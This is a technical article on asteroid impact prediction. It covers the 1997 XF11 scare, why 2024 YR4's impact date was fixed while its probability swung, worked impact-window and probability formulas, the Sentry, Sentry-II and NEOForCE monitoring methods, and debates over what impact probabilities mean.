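Milani and Valsecchi found that the typical observation error would have to be about 4 arcseconds, several times the normal error, for an impact to remain possible.

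On 12 March Eleanor Helin of JPL reported finding the asteroid on films from 1990, which extended the observation arc from three months to eight years. This moved the prediction a long way along the strip, and the predicted time changed from about 1:30 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. Eastern Daylight Time on the same day, according to press information archived by Internet Scout. Between February and mid-March the nominal distance had fallen from some 750,000 km to 46,000 km and then, with the old films, risen to about 960,000 km, while the minimum possible distance was hardly in doubt.

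JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) records that Yeomans and Chodas had found an impact probability of zero before they had the old films, although many newspapers reported that the films had removed the danger. Ten specialists, including Chapman, agreed with JPL's account in a joint statement, NASA's *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth* (1998). They wrote that a few weeks of observations would have been enough to exclude an impact in 2028, "had anyone done the calculations".

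Marsden defended the announcement because it had led to the search that found the 1990 images. He also argued that, without those images, the asteroid might have hit the Earth on a later return, in 2037 or 2040. The two sides ended up nearly agreeing about 2028. According to *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* (Chapman, 1998), Marsden stated in his April correction that the data of 23 December 1997 already ruled out a passage within 0.00019 au (28,000 km). Marsden said in his talk that a closer approach would have required highly unusual circumstances, such as an earlier encounter with another asteroid.

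### Why 2024 YR4 could hit despite its MOID

2024 YR4 had an impact probability above 1% even though its catalogued MOID seems to rule out an impact in the same way. The slides that Farnocchia presented in February 2025 give both that probability and a MOID of 0.003 au. Bolin and colleagues quote a JPL value of 0.00282 au from March 2025, or 422,000 km, which is more than the distance to the Moon and about 50 times the enlarged radius of the Earth.

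This happens because the catalogue MOID belongs to a different date. Uncertainty in the orbit cannot explain it, because astronomers knew the orbit's shape and tilt far too well. Catalogues list an osculating orbit, the ellipse that the object would follow if every influence except the Sun's gravity stopped at a stated moment, called the epoch. According to ESA's *Help* page, its catalogue uses either an epoch near the present, which it updates every 200 days, or one near the middle of the observation arc. The planets keep changing the real orbit after that date. For impact monitoring, Roa and colleagues construct the target plane from the osculating orbit at the time of the closest approach, so their ξ applies to the day of the encounter.

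For 2024 YR4 a rough calculation shows where the catalogue value comes from. The asteroid's orbit is tilted 3.4 degrees and passes through the plane of the Earth's orbit at a place where the Earth is on about 23 December each year. On the 2025 ellipse the asteroid reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun about 2.8 degrees further on. By then its distance from the plane is

147,100,000 km × sin 3.4° × sin 2.8° ≈ 426,000 km

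which is almost exactly the catalogue MOID.

The asteroid's perihelion distance rises from 0.852 au in 2024 to 0.869 au in 2032, an increase of 2.6 million km. Because its perihelion is further out, the asteroid reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun a little over three degrees sooner after perihelion. This moves the crossing back almost to where the asteroid passes through the Earth's plane, which removes most of the gap. Small changes in the tilt and orientation of the orbit can account for the rest. The monitoring systems found possible impacts, which is also evidence that the gap closes, because an orbit can hit only if its ξ on the day is below 8,340 km.

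Nearly all of the rise in the perihelion distance comes after 2028, and Jupiter is the most likely cause. When the asteroid reaches the far end of its orbit in late 2030, Jupiter is only about 2 au away, compared with about 7 au at the same point four years earlier.

For other objects, the distance between the orbits may change more steadily. The theory in *Resonant returns to close approaches* (Valsecchi, Milani and colleagues, 2003) assumes that it changes at a constant rate, much as it did for 1997 XF11. A close encounter with the Earth can also change the MOID suddenly. In their study of 2012 TC4, Valsecchi, Del Vigna and Ceccaroni found that this change could be comparable to the Earth's radius, enough to turn a miss into a possible hit at a later encounter.

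Chapman explains that astronomers class an asteroid as potentially hazardous if its MOID is below 0.05 au, or 7.5 million km, because small changes in its path could make its orbit intersect the Earth's. The asteroid must also reach a minimum size. 2024 YR4 is too small to qualify, but its catalogue MOID was about one-eighteenth of the limit.

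## Why the time is better known than the impact

The possible impact date for 2024 YR4 never changed, but the estimated probability of impact did. Micheli and colleagues record that after the Minor Planet Center announced the asteroid, Aegis, Sentry and NEODyS all published a possible impact on 22 December 2032. At the end of December 2024, JPL gave that impact a probability of about 0.1%. Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025) report in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* that the probability was 1.3% on 27 January and peaked at about 3% on 18 February, and that the impact was formally excluded on 8 March.

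The date was so stable because it depended mainly on the Earth's motion. A collision can happen only near the place where the two orbits meet. The Earth passes that place once a year, at a time astronomers can calculate decades ahead with negligible error. They may not know to within hours or days when the asteroid will get there, but it can hit only if it arrives while the Earth is passing.

Suppose a train runs through a level crossing at 14:02 every day and takes one minute to clear it. A driver who ignores the barriers will reach the crossing at some unknown time in the afternoon. A collision is unlikely, but if one happens, it will happen between 14:02 and 14:03. We can work this out from the railway timetable and a very rough idea of when the driver will arrive.

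### The impact window

The Earth moves along its orbit at 29.8 km per second and is 12,742 km across, so it travels its own diameter in 7.1 minutes. If the Earth had no gravity, the impact window would be that long for an asteroid that, as seen from the Earth, approached at right angles to the Earth's motion.

For 2024 YR4 the window is longer. The Earth's gravity makes the target 1.31 times as wide, which lengthens the window to 9.3 minutes. The asteroid also comes in at an angle of 63 degrees to the Earth's motion, so the Earth crosses its line of approach at only 26.5 km per second. With b_hit for the Earth's enlarged radius, the window is

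w = 2 b_hit / (V sin θ) = 2 × 8,340 km / 26.5 km per second = 629 seconds,

or 10.5 minutes.

This calculation uses the approach speed in NASA's risk table. Valsecchi (2005), in *Close encounters and collisions of Near-Earth asteroids with the Earth*, gives formulas that need only the published orbit:

U = √(3 − 1/a − 2√(a(1 − e²)) cos i)

cos θ = (√(a(1 − e²)) cos i − 1) / U

Here a is the semi-major axis in au, e the eccentricity and i the tilt of the orbit, and U is again a fraction of the Earth's speed. With a = 2.516, e = 0.6615 and i = 3.41 degrees, U is 0.477, or 14.2 km per second, and θ is 67 degrees. The enlarged radius is then 8,110 km and the window 9.9 minutes. This differs slightly from the earlier result because the formulas treat the Earth's orbit as a circle and because the asteroid's orbit changes before 2032, but both calculations give a window of about ten minutes.

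These figures are for an asteroid whose strip of possible positions runs through the middle of the target. If the strip passes the Earth's centre at a distance ξ, the asteroid has less of the target to cross:

w = 2√(b_hit² − ξ²) / (V sin θ)

The window is 13% shorter if the strip runs halfway between the centre and the edge of the enlarged Earth than if it runs through the centre. Its length falls to zero as the strip approaches the edge.

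### The probability of arriving in the window

Let T be the asteroid's arrival time, measured from the moment that would lead to a hit in the middle of the window. The best estimate of T is d, the offset, and its standard deviation is σ. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the probability density of T is

p(t) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(t − d)² / 2σ²)

and the impact probability is the area under this curve between −w/2 and +w/2. When the window is much shorter than σ, the curve hardly changes height across it. The area is then very nearly a thin rectangle, as wide as the window and as high as the curve at t = 0:

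P ≈ w/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor compares the window with the spread of arrival times. The second lowers the probability if the best estimate is many sigmas from the window.

For 2024 YR4, the spread came from a small error in speed. *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* (Kennedy, 2025) reports that in mid-February 2025 a group at the B612 Foundation, which works on protecting the Earth from asteroids, knew the asteroid's velocity to within about 0.3 metres per second. By 2032 that error would grow to a range of positions over 340,000 km long. At 38 km per second, the asteroid covers 340,000 km in 2.5 hours, the same as the sigma for the arrival time calculated from JPL's orbit of 14 February.

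JPL gave each new orbit's nominal distance from the Earth in 2032 and a three-sigma margin. On 29 January the distance was 127,000 km and the margin 1.408 million km, so one sigma was 469,000 km. Almost all of this was along the strip, so dividing by 26.5 km per second converts it into time. The offset was 1.33 hours and sigma was 4.9 hours. The window of 10.5 minutes is 0.175 hours, and so

P ≈ 0.175/(4.9 × 2.507) × exp(−1.33² / (2 × 4.9²)) = 0.0142 × 0.96 = 1.4%

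JPL's own figure that day was 1.3%. The formula also comes close for orbits from earlier and later in the campaign:

| JPL's orbit of | Offset d | Sigma | P from the formula | JPL's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2025 | 26.8 hours | 33.6 hours | 0.15% | 0.14% |
| 29 January | 1.3 hours | 4.9 hours | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 1.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 23 February | 2.8 hours | 0.72 hours | 0.005% | 0.004% |

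The calculation is one-dimensional and treats the approach speed as fixed. It works here because the strip was narrow and ran across the Earth, so whether the asteroid hit depended almost entirely on its timing.

The Moon offers another test. At the end of the 2025 campaign, the positions that would have led to a lunar impact covered 2,630 km of the strip, and their midpoint was 9,800 km from the nominal position. Sigma was 23,000 km. The same formula, with distances in place of times, gives

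P ≈ 2,630/(23,000 × 2.507) × exp(−9,800² / (2 × 23,000²)) = 4.2%

When Wiegert and colleagues followed their 10,000 sample orbits to the Moon, 4.1% of them hit it, with a margin of 0.2%.

### The time, supposing that there is a hit

The conditional distribution of the arrival time follows from the definition of conditional probability. Inside the window, the density of T given a hit is the original density divided by the impact probability:

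p(t | hit) = p(t)/P ≈ p(0) / (w × p(0)) = 1/w

The height of the curve, p(0), cancels, and so do σ and d, which appear only in that height. If the asteroid hits, every arrival time in the window is about equally likely, however poorly astronomers know the asteroid's position along its orbit. A uniform distribution of width w has a standard deviation of w/√12. For 2024 YR4 on 29 January, the standard deviation of the arrival time was 4.9 hours overall, but three minutes among the orbits that hit the Earth.

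New observations change σ and d, so they can change P greatly while hardly changing the conditional time. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, the agency's estimate of P reached 2.8% on 18 February, and observations with the Very Large Telescope halved it the next day. The window was still about ten minutes long and centred on the same moment.

The cancellation is only approximate, because the curve has some slope inside the window. The densities at the two ends of the window differ by a factor of exp(dw/σ²). This factor was 1.01 on 29 January. It was about 2.6 on 23 February, because by then the best estimate was almost four sigma from the window, where a bell curve falls steeply. Arrivals were then more likely at the end of the window nearer the best estimate, but the average arrival time among the hits moved by less than a minute.

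The approximation fails if sigma becomes as short as the window. By then astronomers usually know whether the asteroid will hit, and if it will, further observations narrow the time within the window. Astronomers must also know where the orbits meet, which they don't for every object.

An exact impact time does not mean that the orbit is well known. The asteroid 2022 YO1, about three metres across, is an extreme example. Astronomers observed it for less than ten hours in December 2022 and calculated a 1-in-430 chance that it would hit the Earth on 17 December 2024 at 06:14 UTC. They could calculate the time so exactly from so little data because the calculation depends mainly on where the Earth would be.

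CNEOS published details of 345 possible impact points for 2024 PDC25, an asteroid invented for an emergency-preparedness exercise. The points run along the whole risk corridor, and each has its own position, speed and time of day, but all share one date, 24 April 2041.

### The time of closest approach

The time when an asteroid would hit the Earth is the same as the time when it will pass closest only if it hits or very nearly does. If it misses because it is early or late, its closest approach comes at a different time, and for 2024 YR4 the difference is about twice the delay.

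The factor follows from the motion relative to the Earth. An asteroid that is late by Δt is displaced backwards by its speed around the Sun times Δt. The part of this displacement that lies along the line of approach is (U + V cos θ) × Δt. Relative to the Earth, the asteroid covers that extra distance at speed U, so its closest approach comes later by

Δt × (1 + (V/U) cos θ)

With V = 29.8 km per second, U = 13.26 km per second and cos θ = 0.454, the factor in brackets is 2.02.

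The orbit in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* provides a check. Its ζ of −280,610 km means that the asteroid will be 2 hours 56 minutes early, so its closest approach should come almost six hours before the supposed impact at 14:02 UTC. JPL's detailed prediction is 08:22 UTC, 5 hours 40 minutes before the supposed impact. The small difference is reasonable for a calculation that treats the approach path as a straight line.

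In January 2025 the time of closest approach was far less certain. JPL's orbit of 22 January had a three-sigma margin of almost three days either way. Astronomers could not say which day the asteroid would pass the Earth, although they could already give the hour at which it might hit.

The article in The Watchers confused the time of an impact with the time of closest approach in a miss when it gave 14:02 UTC for a miss at 106,200 km. At that distance the asteroid would have been 67 minutes early or late, and its closest approach would have been about twice that, more than two hours, before or after 14:02. The article's margin of ten minutes either way does fit an impact, because the same doubling spreads the possible impact times over roughly twenty minutes.

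The possible lunar impacts show the same effect on a smaller scale. The range of positions that would have produced a hit corresponds to 99 seconds of arrival time, or a little over three minutes by the clock. Wiegert and colleagues found that all their simulated impacts happened within a few minutes of 15:20 UTC.

For a different angle of approach, the closest approach can come between the arrivals of the two bodies. The comet C/2013 A1 (Siding Spring) missed Mars in October 2014 because it was early. *Trajectory analysis for the nucleus and dust of comet C/2013 A1* (2014) gives its lead over the planet as 171 minutes. The paper predicted that the comet would cross the plane of Mars's orbit 69 minutes before the closest approach, and that Mars would cross the plane of the comet's orbit 99 minutes after it.

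### The same day in different years

The place where an asteroid's orbit meets the Earth's changes slowly, and the Earth returns to it at the same time every year. If an asteroid has several possible impacts, they therefore often fall on the same calendar day in different years.

JPL's *Sentry API* (2021), a guide to the data that Sentry publishes, includes a listing for 2019 BO, an asteroid about eight metres across. Astronomers made 21 observations of it over 19 days in January and February 2019. Two of its nine possible impacts are:

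| Date (UTC) | Time of day | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 16.13 January 2055 | about 03:00 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 16.23 January 2067 | about 05:30 | 1 in 980,000 |

The listing gives the date to a hundredth of a day, or 14.4 minutes. The asteroid's approach speed is 7.28 km per second, slow enough for gravity to make the Earth's effective radius 1.83 times its real one. This makes the impact window at least 13 minutes long, so giving the time to the second would be of little use.

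According to the same guide, these probabilities could easily be several times too high or too low, and some may be off by a factor of ten or more. The true odds for 2055 could therefore be 1 in 500,000 or 1 in 5 million, but an impact would still happen at about three in the morning.

The two times differ by 2.4 hours, mostly because of the calendar. The Earth takes 365.2564 days to return to the same point relative to the stars. Twelve of these orbits take 4,383.08 days, but 16 January 2055 and 16 January 2067 are 4,383 days apart. The Earth therefore reaches the crossing point 0.08 days, or nearly two hours, later in 2067 than in 2055. Rounding and a slight shift in the orbits could account for the remaining half hour.

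The dates can also drift, because the planets keep changing the asteroid's orbit and can move the crossing point. The guide has another example in 2011 AM37, with possible impacts on 11.42 January 2048 and 10.54 January 2063. If the crossing point had not moved, the later date would have been 11.27 January, about 17 hours after the one listed. This shift corresponds to about 0.7 degrees around the Earth's orbit.

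The possible impact dates also tend to fall close to the anniversary of the discovery. Telescopes usually find small asteroids when they are near the Earth, which happens when both bodies are close to the crossing point. 2019 BO was first observed on 17 January 2019, and its possible impacts were on 16 January. 2024 YR4 was discovered on 27 December 2024, and its possible impact in 2032 was on 22 December. After astronomers ruled that impact out, a very unlikely one on 22 December 2047 remained possible until 2026.

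The asteroid does not need to come back every year. It can hit the Earth on one of these days only if, after some number of revolutions, it reaches the crossing point within the same few minutes as the Earth. An orbit that meets the Earth's in two places can have two sets of possible impact dates, in different seasons.

### A date for an asteroid that could have been anywhere

Astronomers observed 2005 ED224, an asteroid about 54 metres across, for only three days in March 2005. Its orbital period was 2.6 years, give or take 0.3, so by March 2023 it might have completed between 6.2 and 7.8 revolutions. Its possible positions formed a line billions of kilometres long that wrapped all the way around its orbit.

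Sentry nevertheless listed a possible impact on 11 March 2023, with odds of 1 in 500,000. JPL's nominal orbit put the asteroid 2.7 au from the Earth on that day. Nominal orbits from other groups, computed from the same three days of data, gave distances from 0.95 to 4.0 au. At 4.0 au the asteroid would have been on the far side of the Sun.

The formula for P does not apply here, because the uncertainty region no longer resembles a bell curve around one arrival time. A rougher calculation gives the size of the risk. Suppose that the asteroid was equally likely to be anywhere in its 2.6-year cycle. Valsecchi's formulas give a window of about eight minutes for its orbit, and 2.6 years contain about 1.4 million minutes, so the chance of an arrival within the window would be

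8 / 1,400,000 ≈ 1 in 170,000

The listed odds were about three times longer. One would expect longer odds, because many of the possible orbits passed too far from the Earth's orbit for a collision at any time.

The date was precise even though almost nothing was known about the asteroid's position. The three days of observations showed roughly where the two orbits met, and the Earth passes that place around 11 March each year. Sentry listed other possible impacts for the asteroid on 11 March 2018, 11 March 2030 and 10 March 2064.

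Astronomers learned almost nothing about the asteroid when it did not hit the Earth on 11 March 2023. They had already thought a miss overwhelmingly likely, and a miss was consistent with nearly every position the asteroid could have had, on either side of the Sun.

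## How the impact probability is calculated

One short formula reproduced JPL's figures for 2024 YR4 because only a single encounter mattered and only the arrival time was in doubt. Monitoring systems have a harder job. They check the known near-Earth asteroids for a century ahead without knowing in advance which dates are dangerous. A close encounter with a planet can also scatter the possible orbits so widely that several separate groups of them reach the Earth later. Each group that hits on one date by one path is a virtual impactor. Its probability is

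P = ∫ q(x) dx

where x stands for the six unknowns of the orbit, q is the bell-shaped density around the nominal orbit, and the integral covers only the orbits in the virtual impactor. No exact solution exists for a real asteroid, so a program has to find the virtual impactor and then estimate the integral.

### Monte Carlo sampling

The simplest method is to try a large number of orbits. A program draws them at random from the uncertainty region, more of them near the nominal orbit, follows each one into the future and counts the hits. Astronomers call these sample orbits virtual asteroids. If a fraction P of n virtual asteroids hit, the estimate has a sigma of

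√(P(1 − P)/n)

For the 10,000 orbits that Wiegert and colleagues followed to the Moon, of which 4.1% hit, this gives 0.2%, the margin they reported.

The method becomes very slow when the probability is small. Vavilov and Hestroffer (2025) calculate in *NEOForCE* that estimating an impact probability P to within about 30% requires 10/P virtual asteroids. This is about 330 for a probability of 3%, but 100 million for a probability of 1 in 10 million. Roa and colleagues report that following 10 million virtual asteroids for a hundred years typically takes 14 days, so 100 million would take 140 days for one real asteroid.

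Monte Carlo sampling makes no assumption about how the uncertainty region stretches, bends or breaks up. Astronomers therefore use it to check faster methods.

### The line of variations

Milani's line of variations method reduces the work by searching along the one direction in which the orbit is poorly known. CLOMON-2, the program behind NEODyS, and JPL's Sentry both began with this method. JPL has run Sentry since 2002, according to *Completeness of Impact Monitoring* (2018).

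The program places virtual asteroids along the line, out to five sigma on either side in Sentry's case, and follows each one for a century. At every encounter, neighbouring virtual asteroids cross the target plane at neighbouring points. If two of these points lie on opposite sides of the Earth, some orbit between them probably hits, and the program narrows the gap until it finds one. The greater the distance that one sigma along the line covers on the target plane, the smaller the share of the probability that falls on the Earth.

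A few thousand orbits can thus replace many millions. *Long-term impact risk for (101955) 1999 RQ36* (2009) tests this idea on the asteroid now called Bennu. Its Monte Carlo samples came from all seven dimensions of the uncertainty region, but most of those that hit or nearly hit the Earth in 2182 lay in a very narrow strip.

The search can miss an impact when the virtual asteroids are too far apart. *Improving impact monitoring through Line Of Variations densification* traces missed impacts to encounters in which only one, two or three virtual asteroids reach the target plane, and adds more of them there. The search can also miss an impact if the line bends sharply between two points. The first Sentry could not automatically allow for the Yarkovsky effect, so JPL's staff analysed Apophis, Bennu and 1950 DA by hand. According to NASA, its calculations also sometimes broke down after extremely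 close encounters with the Earth.

### The impact pseudo-observation

JPL replaced the method in July 2021 with Sentry-II, which searches the whole uncertainty region. Its steps are:

1. The program draws 10,000 virtual asteroids from all six dimensions of the region, follows them for 100 years and notes every approach within 0.1 au (15 million km) of the Earth.
2. It sorts the approaches by date and starts a new group after a gap of more than 45 days, or when the same virtual asteroid turns up again. Within each group it separates virtual asteroids that arrived by different paths and picks at least one from each path.
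3. Starting from each of these, it fits the orbit again, with an impact added to the data as if somebody had observed it.
4. If the new orbit hits the Earth and lies within seven sigma of the nominal one, the program has found a virtual impactor. It estimates the probability by sampling orbits around it.
5. It merges virtual impactors that turn out to be the same.

The added impact is the pseudo-observation. Its residual is the distance from the Earth's centre on the target plane, so the quantity that the program minimises becomes

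Q′ = Q + (ξ² + ζ²)/σ_b²

Here Q is the usual sum of squared residuals. The program scales ξ and ζ so that the enlarged Earth has its real radius, and initially sets σ_b to a tenth of that radius, about 640 km. An orbit that misses by 64,000 km then has a penalty of 100², or 10,000. Moving the orbit along the poorly known direction reduces this penalty and hardly increases Q, so the fit moves the orbit that way until it reaches the Earth or moving it further would fit the telescope data too poorly.

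The sampling in step 4 works differently from the simple Monte Carlo method. The program draws 100,000 orbits from a narrower bell curve p, centred on the virtual impactor, so that roughly 40% to 80% of them hit. It has deliberately picked too many hits, so it counts each one only in proportion to how likely it was under the original curve q:

P ≈ (1/N) × sum of q(x)/p(x) over the hits

Statisticians call this importance sampling. To save time, the program does not follow all 100,000 orbits. It treats the shift of the point on the target plane as proportional to small changes in the orbit, and checks this by following 20 orbits in full. If the check fails, it follows 200 orbits in full instead. For one possible impact of the asteroid 2017 LD in June 2079, assuming proportionality would have made the probability more than ten times too high.

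### A possible impact and a near miss

The asteroid 2000 SB45, about 46 metres across, shows how the pseudo-observation works. Its orbit was calculated from 18 observations made from 27 to 29 September 2000. JPL's guide lists 227 possible impacts for it between 2068 and 2118.

For the encounter of October 2080, Sentry-II started from a virtual asteroid that passed about 75,000 km from the Earth's centre. After two rounds of the fit, the orbit hit the Earth. The impact probability was 0.000048, or 1 in 21,000, so the original 10,000 virtual asteroids would have contained an average of about 0.5 impacts. If 60% of the orbits drawn for importance sampling hit the Earth, each of those counted on average as 0.00008 of an impact.

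For the 2073 encounter, the strip of possible positions also ran close to the Earth. The fit moved along the strip and stopped about 10,000 km from the Earth's centre on the scaled target plane, where the Earth's radius is 6,420 km. Moving any closer would have required changing the orbit in a direction that the observations had already fixed, so an impact in 2073 is impossible, however early or late the asteroid arrives.

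2000 SB45 has 15 virtual impactors on 8 October 2084, because earlier encounters with the Earth could send it back by 15 different paths. One of them accounts for most of the impact probability. The combined probability for all 15 is 0.000026 in both Sentry-II and a Monte Carlo run, and 0.000025 in the old Sentry.

### What Sentry-II can miss

Roa and colleagues estimate that Sentry-II finds 99% of virtual impactors with a probability of 3 in 10 million. It can reach so far below 1 in 10,000 because it needs only one virtual asteroid within 0.1 au on the right path, and far more orbits come that close than hit. The expected number is

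n = N × P × d/(λR)

where N is 10,000, d is 0.1 au and λR is the enlarged radius of the Earth. At an approach speed of 15 km per second λR is about 8,000 km, so d/(λR) is about 1,870 and n is 5.6 for a probability of 3 in 10 million. The chance of getting none is e^(−5.6), or 0.4%. Slower objects have a larger λ and therefore a smaller n, and the 99% is an average over the speeds of real impactors. The share that Sentry-II finds falls to about 80% at 1 in 10 million and below 20% at 1 in 100 million.

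Sentry-II takes a median of 41 minutes per asteroid, compared with 21 for the old system, Sentry. When JPL ran both on all known near-Earth asteroids, Sentry-II found 1,214 with at least one possible impact and Sentry found 1,134. Sentry-II handles the Yarkovsky effect without manual work. A possible impact of 2009 FD in 2190 depends on this effect. Sentry-II gave it a probability of 1.1 in 100 million, and a dedicated Monte Carlo study gave 1.5 in 100 million, which agrees within the errors.

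Impact probabilities are hardest to calculate for objects whose orbits resemble the Earth's. The asteroid 2000 SG344 approaches at only 1.4 km per second, and after 2070 its possible encounters form a continuous sequence. Monte Carlo sampling gave it a total impact probability of 0.33%, Sentry-II 0.29% and Sentry 0.26%. For 2012 HG2, Sentry gave 0.28% and the other two gave 0.17%, but Sentry-II matched the Monte Carlo result only with tighter numerical tolerances.

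### The semi-linear method

NEOForCE, which Vavilov and Hestroffer developed at Paris Observatory, goes back to the line of variations but searches it differently. It places 5,001 virtual asteroids on the line and gives each a small uncertainty region that extends to its neighbours. Over the years, each region spreads along the asteroid's orbit into a banana shape. The program therefore looks for dates when the Earth comes close to a virtual asteroid's orbit, even if the virtual asteroid itself is up to 1 au away.

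For each such date, the program calculates the highest possible probability of an impact and drops the date if that is below 5 in 100 million. Otherwise it calculates how to change the starting orbit so that the asteroid meets the Earth. This calculation assumes that the asteroid's later position shifts in proportion to the change in its starting orbit. That is only roughly true, so the program follows the changed orbit in full and corrects it again, up to ten times. Vavilov and Hestroffer call the method semi-linear for this reason. To save time, the program first discards any asteroid whose possible orbits never come within 0.02 au of the Earth's orbit, which leaves about 15,000 of 40,000.

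A test on five asteroids compared NEOForCE with Sentry-II, using JPL's orbits and covariance matrices. The two systems mostly agreed on impacts with probabilities above 1 in 10 million, though for 2000 SG344 they agreed only down to about 1 in a million. NEOForCE found a possible impact of 2023 DO in March 2085 with a probability of 1.8 in a million, and one of 2008 JL3 in April 2109 with a probability of 1.3 in a million. Sentry-II listed neither, although it should almost never miss an impact that likely. Either Sentry-II missed them or NEOForCE found impacts that do not exist. Ten million Monte Carlo samples would settle the question. For 2023 DO, about 18 of them should hit the Earth on the predicted date if NEOForCE is right.

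### Why the centres' numbers differ

The test of NEOForCE used JPL's orbits, so it checked the search for impacts but not the orbits. All the methods start from a nominal orbit and its uncertainty region, so an error in either carries over to the probability.

The effect of a change in the best estimate or its sigma depends on where the Earth lies in the uncertainty region. JPL's orbit of 23 February 2025 put 2024 YR4 2.8 hours from the impact window with a sigma of 0.72 hours, for which the one-dimensional formula gives an impact probability of 0.005%. With the same offset and a sigma of 1 hour, it gives 0.14%, 27 times as much. On 29 January the Earth was near the middle of the region, and moving the best estimate by two hours would have lowered the probability only from 1.4% to 1.1%.

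The formula also helps to explain the disagreement of January 2025, when ESA's estimate of 0.99% was about twice JPL's. For a given sigma, the probability is highest when the best estimate lies exactly in the window:

P_max = w/(σ√(2π))

With a window of 0.175 hours, the impact probability can reach 0.99% only if sigma is below about 7 hours. JPL's sigma on 22 January was close to 12 hours, so ESA's uncertainty region must have been much shorter than JPL's, although both teams had the same observations. Any of the choices the specialists compared that week, from the weights to the allowance for clock errors, could have caused the difference.

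Farnocchia concluded from the episode that observers' own error estimates and direct contact with the most important observers were extremely valuable. Having many observers also kept the centres from following the bias of a single station. He advised using negative observations, images in which the asteroid does not appear, only as a last resort and after review. The Minor Planet Center has written conditions for accepting them, which the Arizona images of September 2016 did not meet, according to Micheli and colleagues.

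*A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting*, a study of the same asteroid after the alert, shows how much such choices can matter. Its method sorts the observations into three groups by the asteroid's brightness, measures how widely the residuals in each group scatter, and resets the weights to match. The team recomputed the probability for ten dates between 15 January and 20 February 2025, with and without rejecting observations whose residuals exceeded three sigma. For the data up to 19 February the results were:

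| | Standard weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers rejected | 2.8% | 0.011% |
| All observations kept | 3.2% | 5.1% |

With the new weights, whether outliers were rejected changed the impact probability by a factor of 450. When they were rejected, the probability stayed below 0.5% on all ten dates, so IAWN would not have issued its notice.

There is some evidence for these lower figures. In seven of the ten cases, the new orbit predicted the later observations better, and JWST's position from May 2025 lay inside all of the smaller uncertainty regions at three sigma. But the ten data sets overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than ten independent tests. The new scheme also rejected 109 of the 445 observations available on 20 February, compared with eight under the standard weights. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the stated sigmas, a three-sigma rule would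 reject well under 1%. The new sigmas were therefore probably too small for the data as a whole, and the uncertainty regions based on them may be too small as well. The asteroid will miss, but this does not show that 0.011% was the right impact probability in February 2025, since a 97% chance of a miss is also consistent with that outcome.

The new weights sometimes raised the probability. Compared with the standard weights, they raised the chance of an Earth impact in 2047, which astronomers have since ruled out, from about 0.006% to 0.016%, and the chance of a Moon impact in 2032 from 2.5% to 3.7%.

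Assumptions of this kind are hard to verify, which is why JPL cautions that Sentry's probabilities can be "inaccurate by a factor of a few". Statistical error from the sampling is usually much smaller than this. The two lunar figures differ by less than a factor of two, but both use all the observations from 2024 and 2025.

### Frequency or degree of belief

Statisticians disagree about what an impact probability means. Frequentists use probability only for things that vary from trial to trial, such as the roll of a die or the errors in a measurement, which excludes an asteroid's course. Bayesians also use it for a degree of belief about a fixed but unknown fact, such as whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth.

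D'Abramo (2010), in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, proposes a frequency instead. He asks what share of the asteroids that monitoring systems list will eventually hit:

W = (impacts per year) / (newly listed asteroids per year)

Both counts are for asteroids of one size. He approximates the yearly number of impacts by asteroids of at least D metres as 20 × D^(−2.4), so an asteroid of 300 to 390 metres hits about once every 94,000 years. For Apophis he puts W below 1 in a million, while the monitoring systems had initially calculated an impact probability of about 1 in 38 for 2029.

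W is a reasonable estimate for somebody who knows only that an asteroid is on the list. But it doesn't depend on the observations of that asteroid, so W for Apophis would have been the same even if observations had raised the calculated probability to 50%. W also falls whenever a better search adds improbable impacts to the list, although no asteroid becomes safer. The calculated probability already accounts for how rare impacts are. They are rare because the Earth is a small target, and the calculation includes the Earth's size.

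A fairer test would be to collect all the asteroids whose probability reached 1% and see whether about one in a hundred hit. Farnocchia gives about 5,000 years as the average interval between impacts by objects the size of 2024 YR4, so an object of that size should reach 1% about every fifty years, too rarely for anyone to run this test. Astronomers can instead check how often asteroids turn up inside their predicted uncertainty regions, which gives an observed frequency based on thousands of objects.

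### False confidence

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) raise a more serious objection, based on close passes between satellites, in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. Operators calculate a collision probability from two uncertain orbits. As the uncertainty grows, this probability rises at first, then falls because the possible positions spread over an area much larger than the satellites. Poor tracking data can therefore make a collision look unlikely.

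Suppose that the combined radius of the satellites is R and the uncertainty is S in every direction. Even if the best estimate is a head-on collision, the probability cannot exceed

1 − exp(−R²/(2S²))

When S = 10R, the calculated collision probability is at most 0.5%, so the operator will be at least 99.5% confident of a miss whether or not the satellites are about to collide. A NASA team treats a probability above 0.044% as high risk. When S = 20R, only 65% of head-on collisions exceed that threshold, and when S is above about 34R, none do.

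The false confidence theorem generalises this. For any ordinary probability distribution over a fixed unknown quantity, some false statement will almost always receive a high probability. The proof uses a tiny interval around the true value. The statement that the value lies outside the interval is false, but the interval is so small that nearly all the probability falls outside it. "These satellites will not collide" is a statement of this kind. Balch and colleagues conclude that calculating the probability of an event that is not random is not generally safe. In their contrasting example, a satellite on a collision course has a faulty thruster that fires in a random direction. A wider spread of outcomes would make that satellite safer, but recomputing its orbit from worse data would not.

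The same limit applied to 2024 YR4. On 6 January 2025 sigma was 33.6 hours, so P_max was 0.2%. JPL could not have calculated a higher probability from an orbit that uncertain, even if the asteroid had been heading for the centre of the Earth. The probability JPL calculated that day was 0.14%. It could not reach IAWN's 1% threshold until sigma fell below 7 hours.

Balch and colleagues ask how often the impact probability would be reassuringly low when a collision is coming. Defenders of the impact probability can reply that it instead estimates how often an asteroid would hit, given data like these. If a thousand asteroids each had a probability of 0.2%, and the estimated errors were realistic, about two would hit. A low probability based on poor data is wrong only if people take it as proof that the object is safe.

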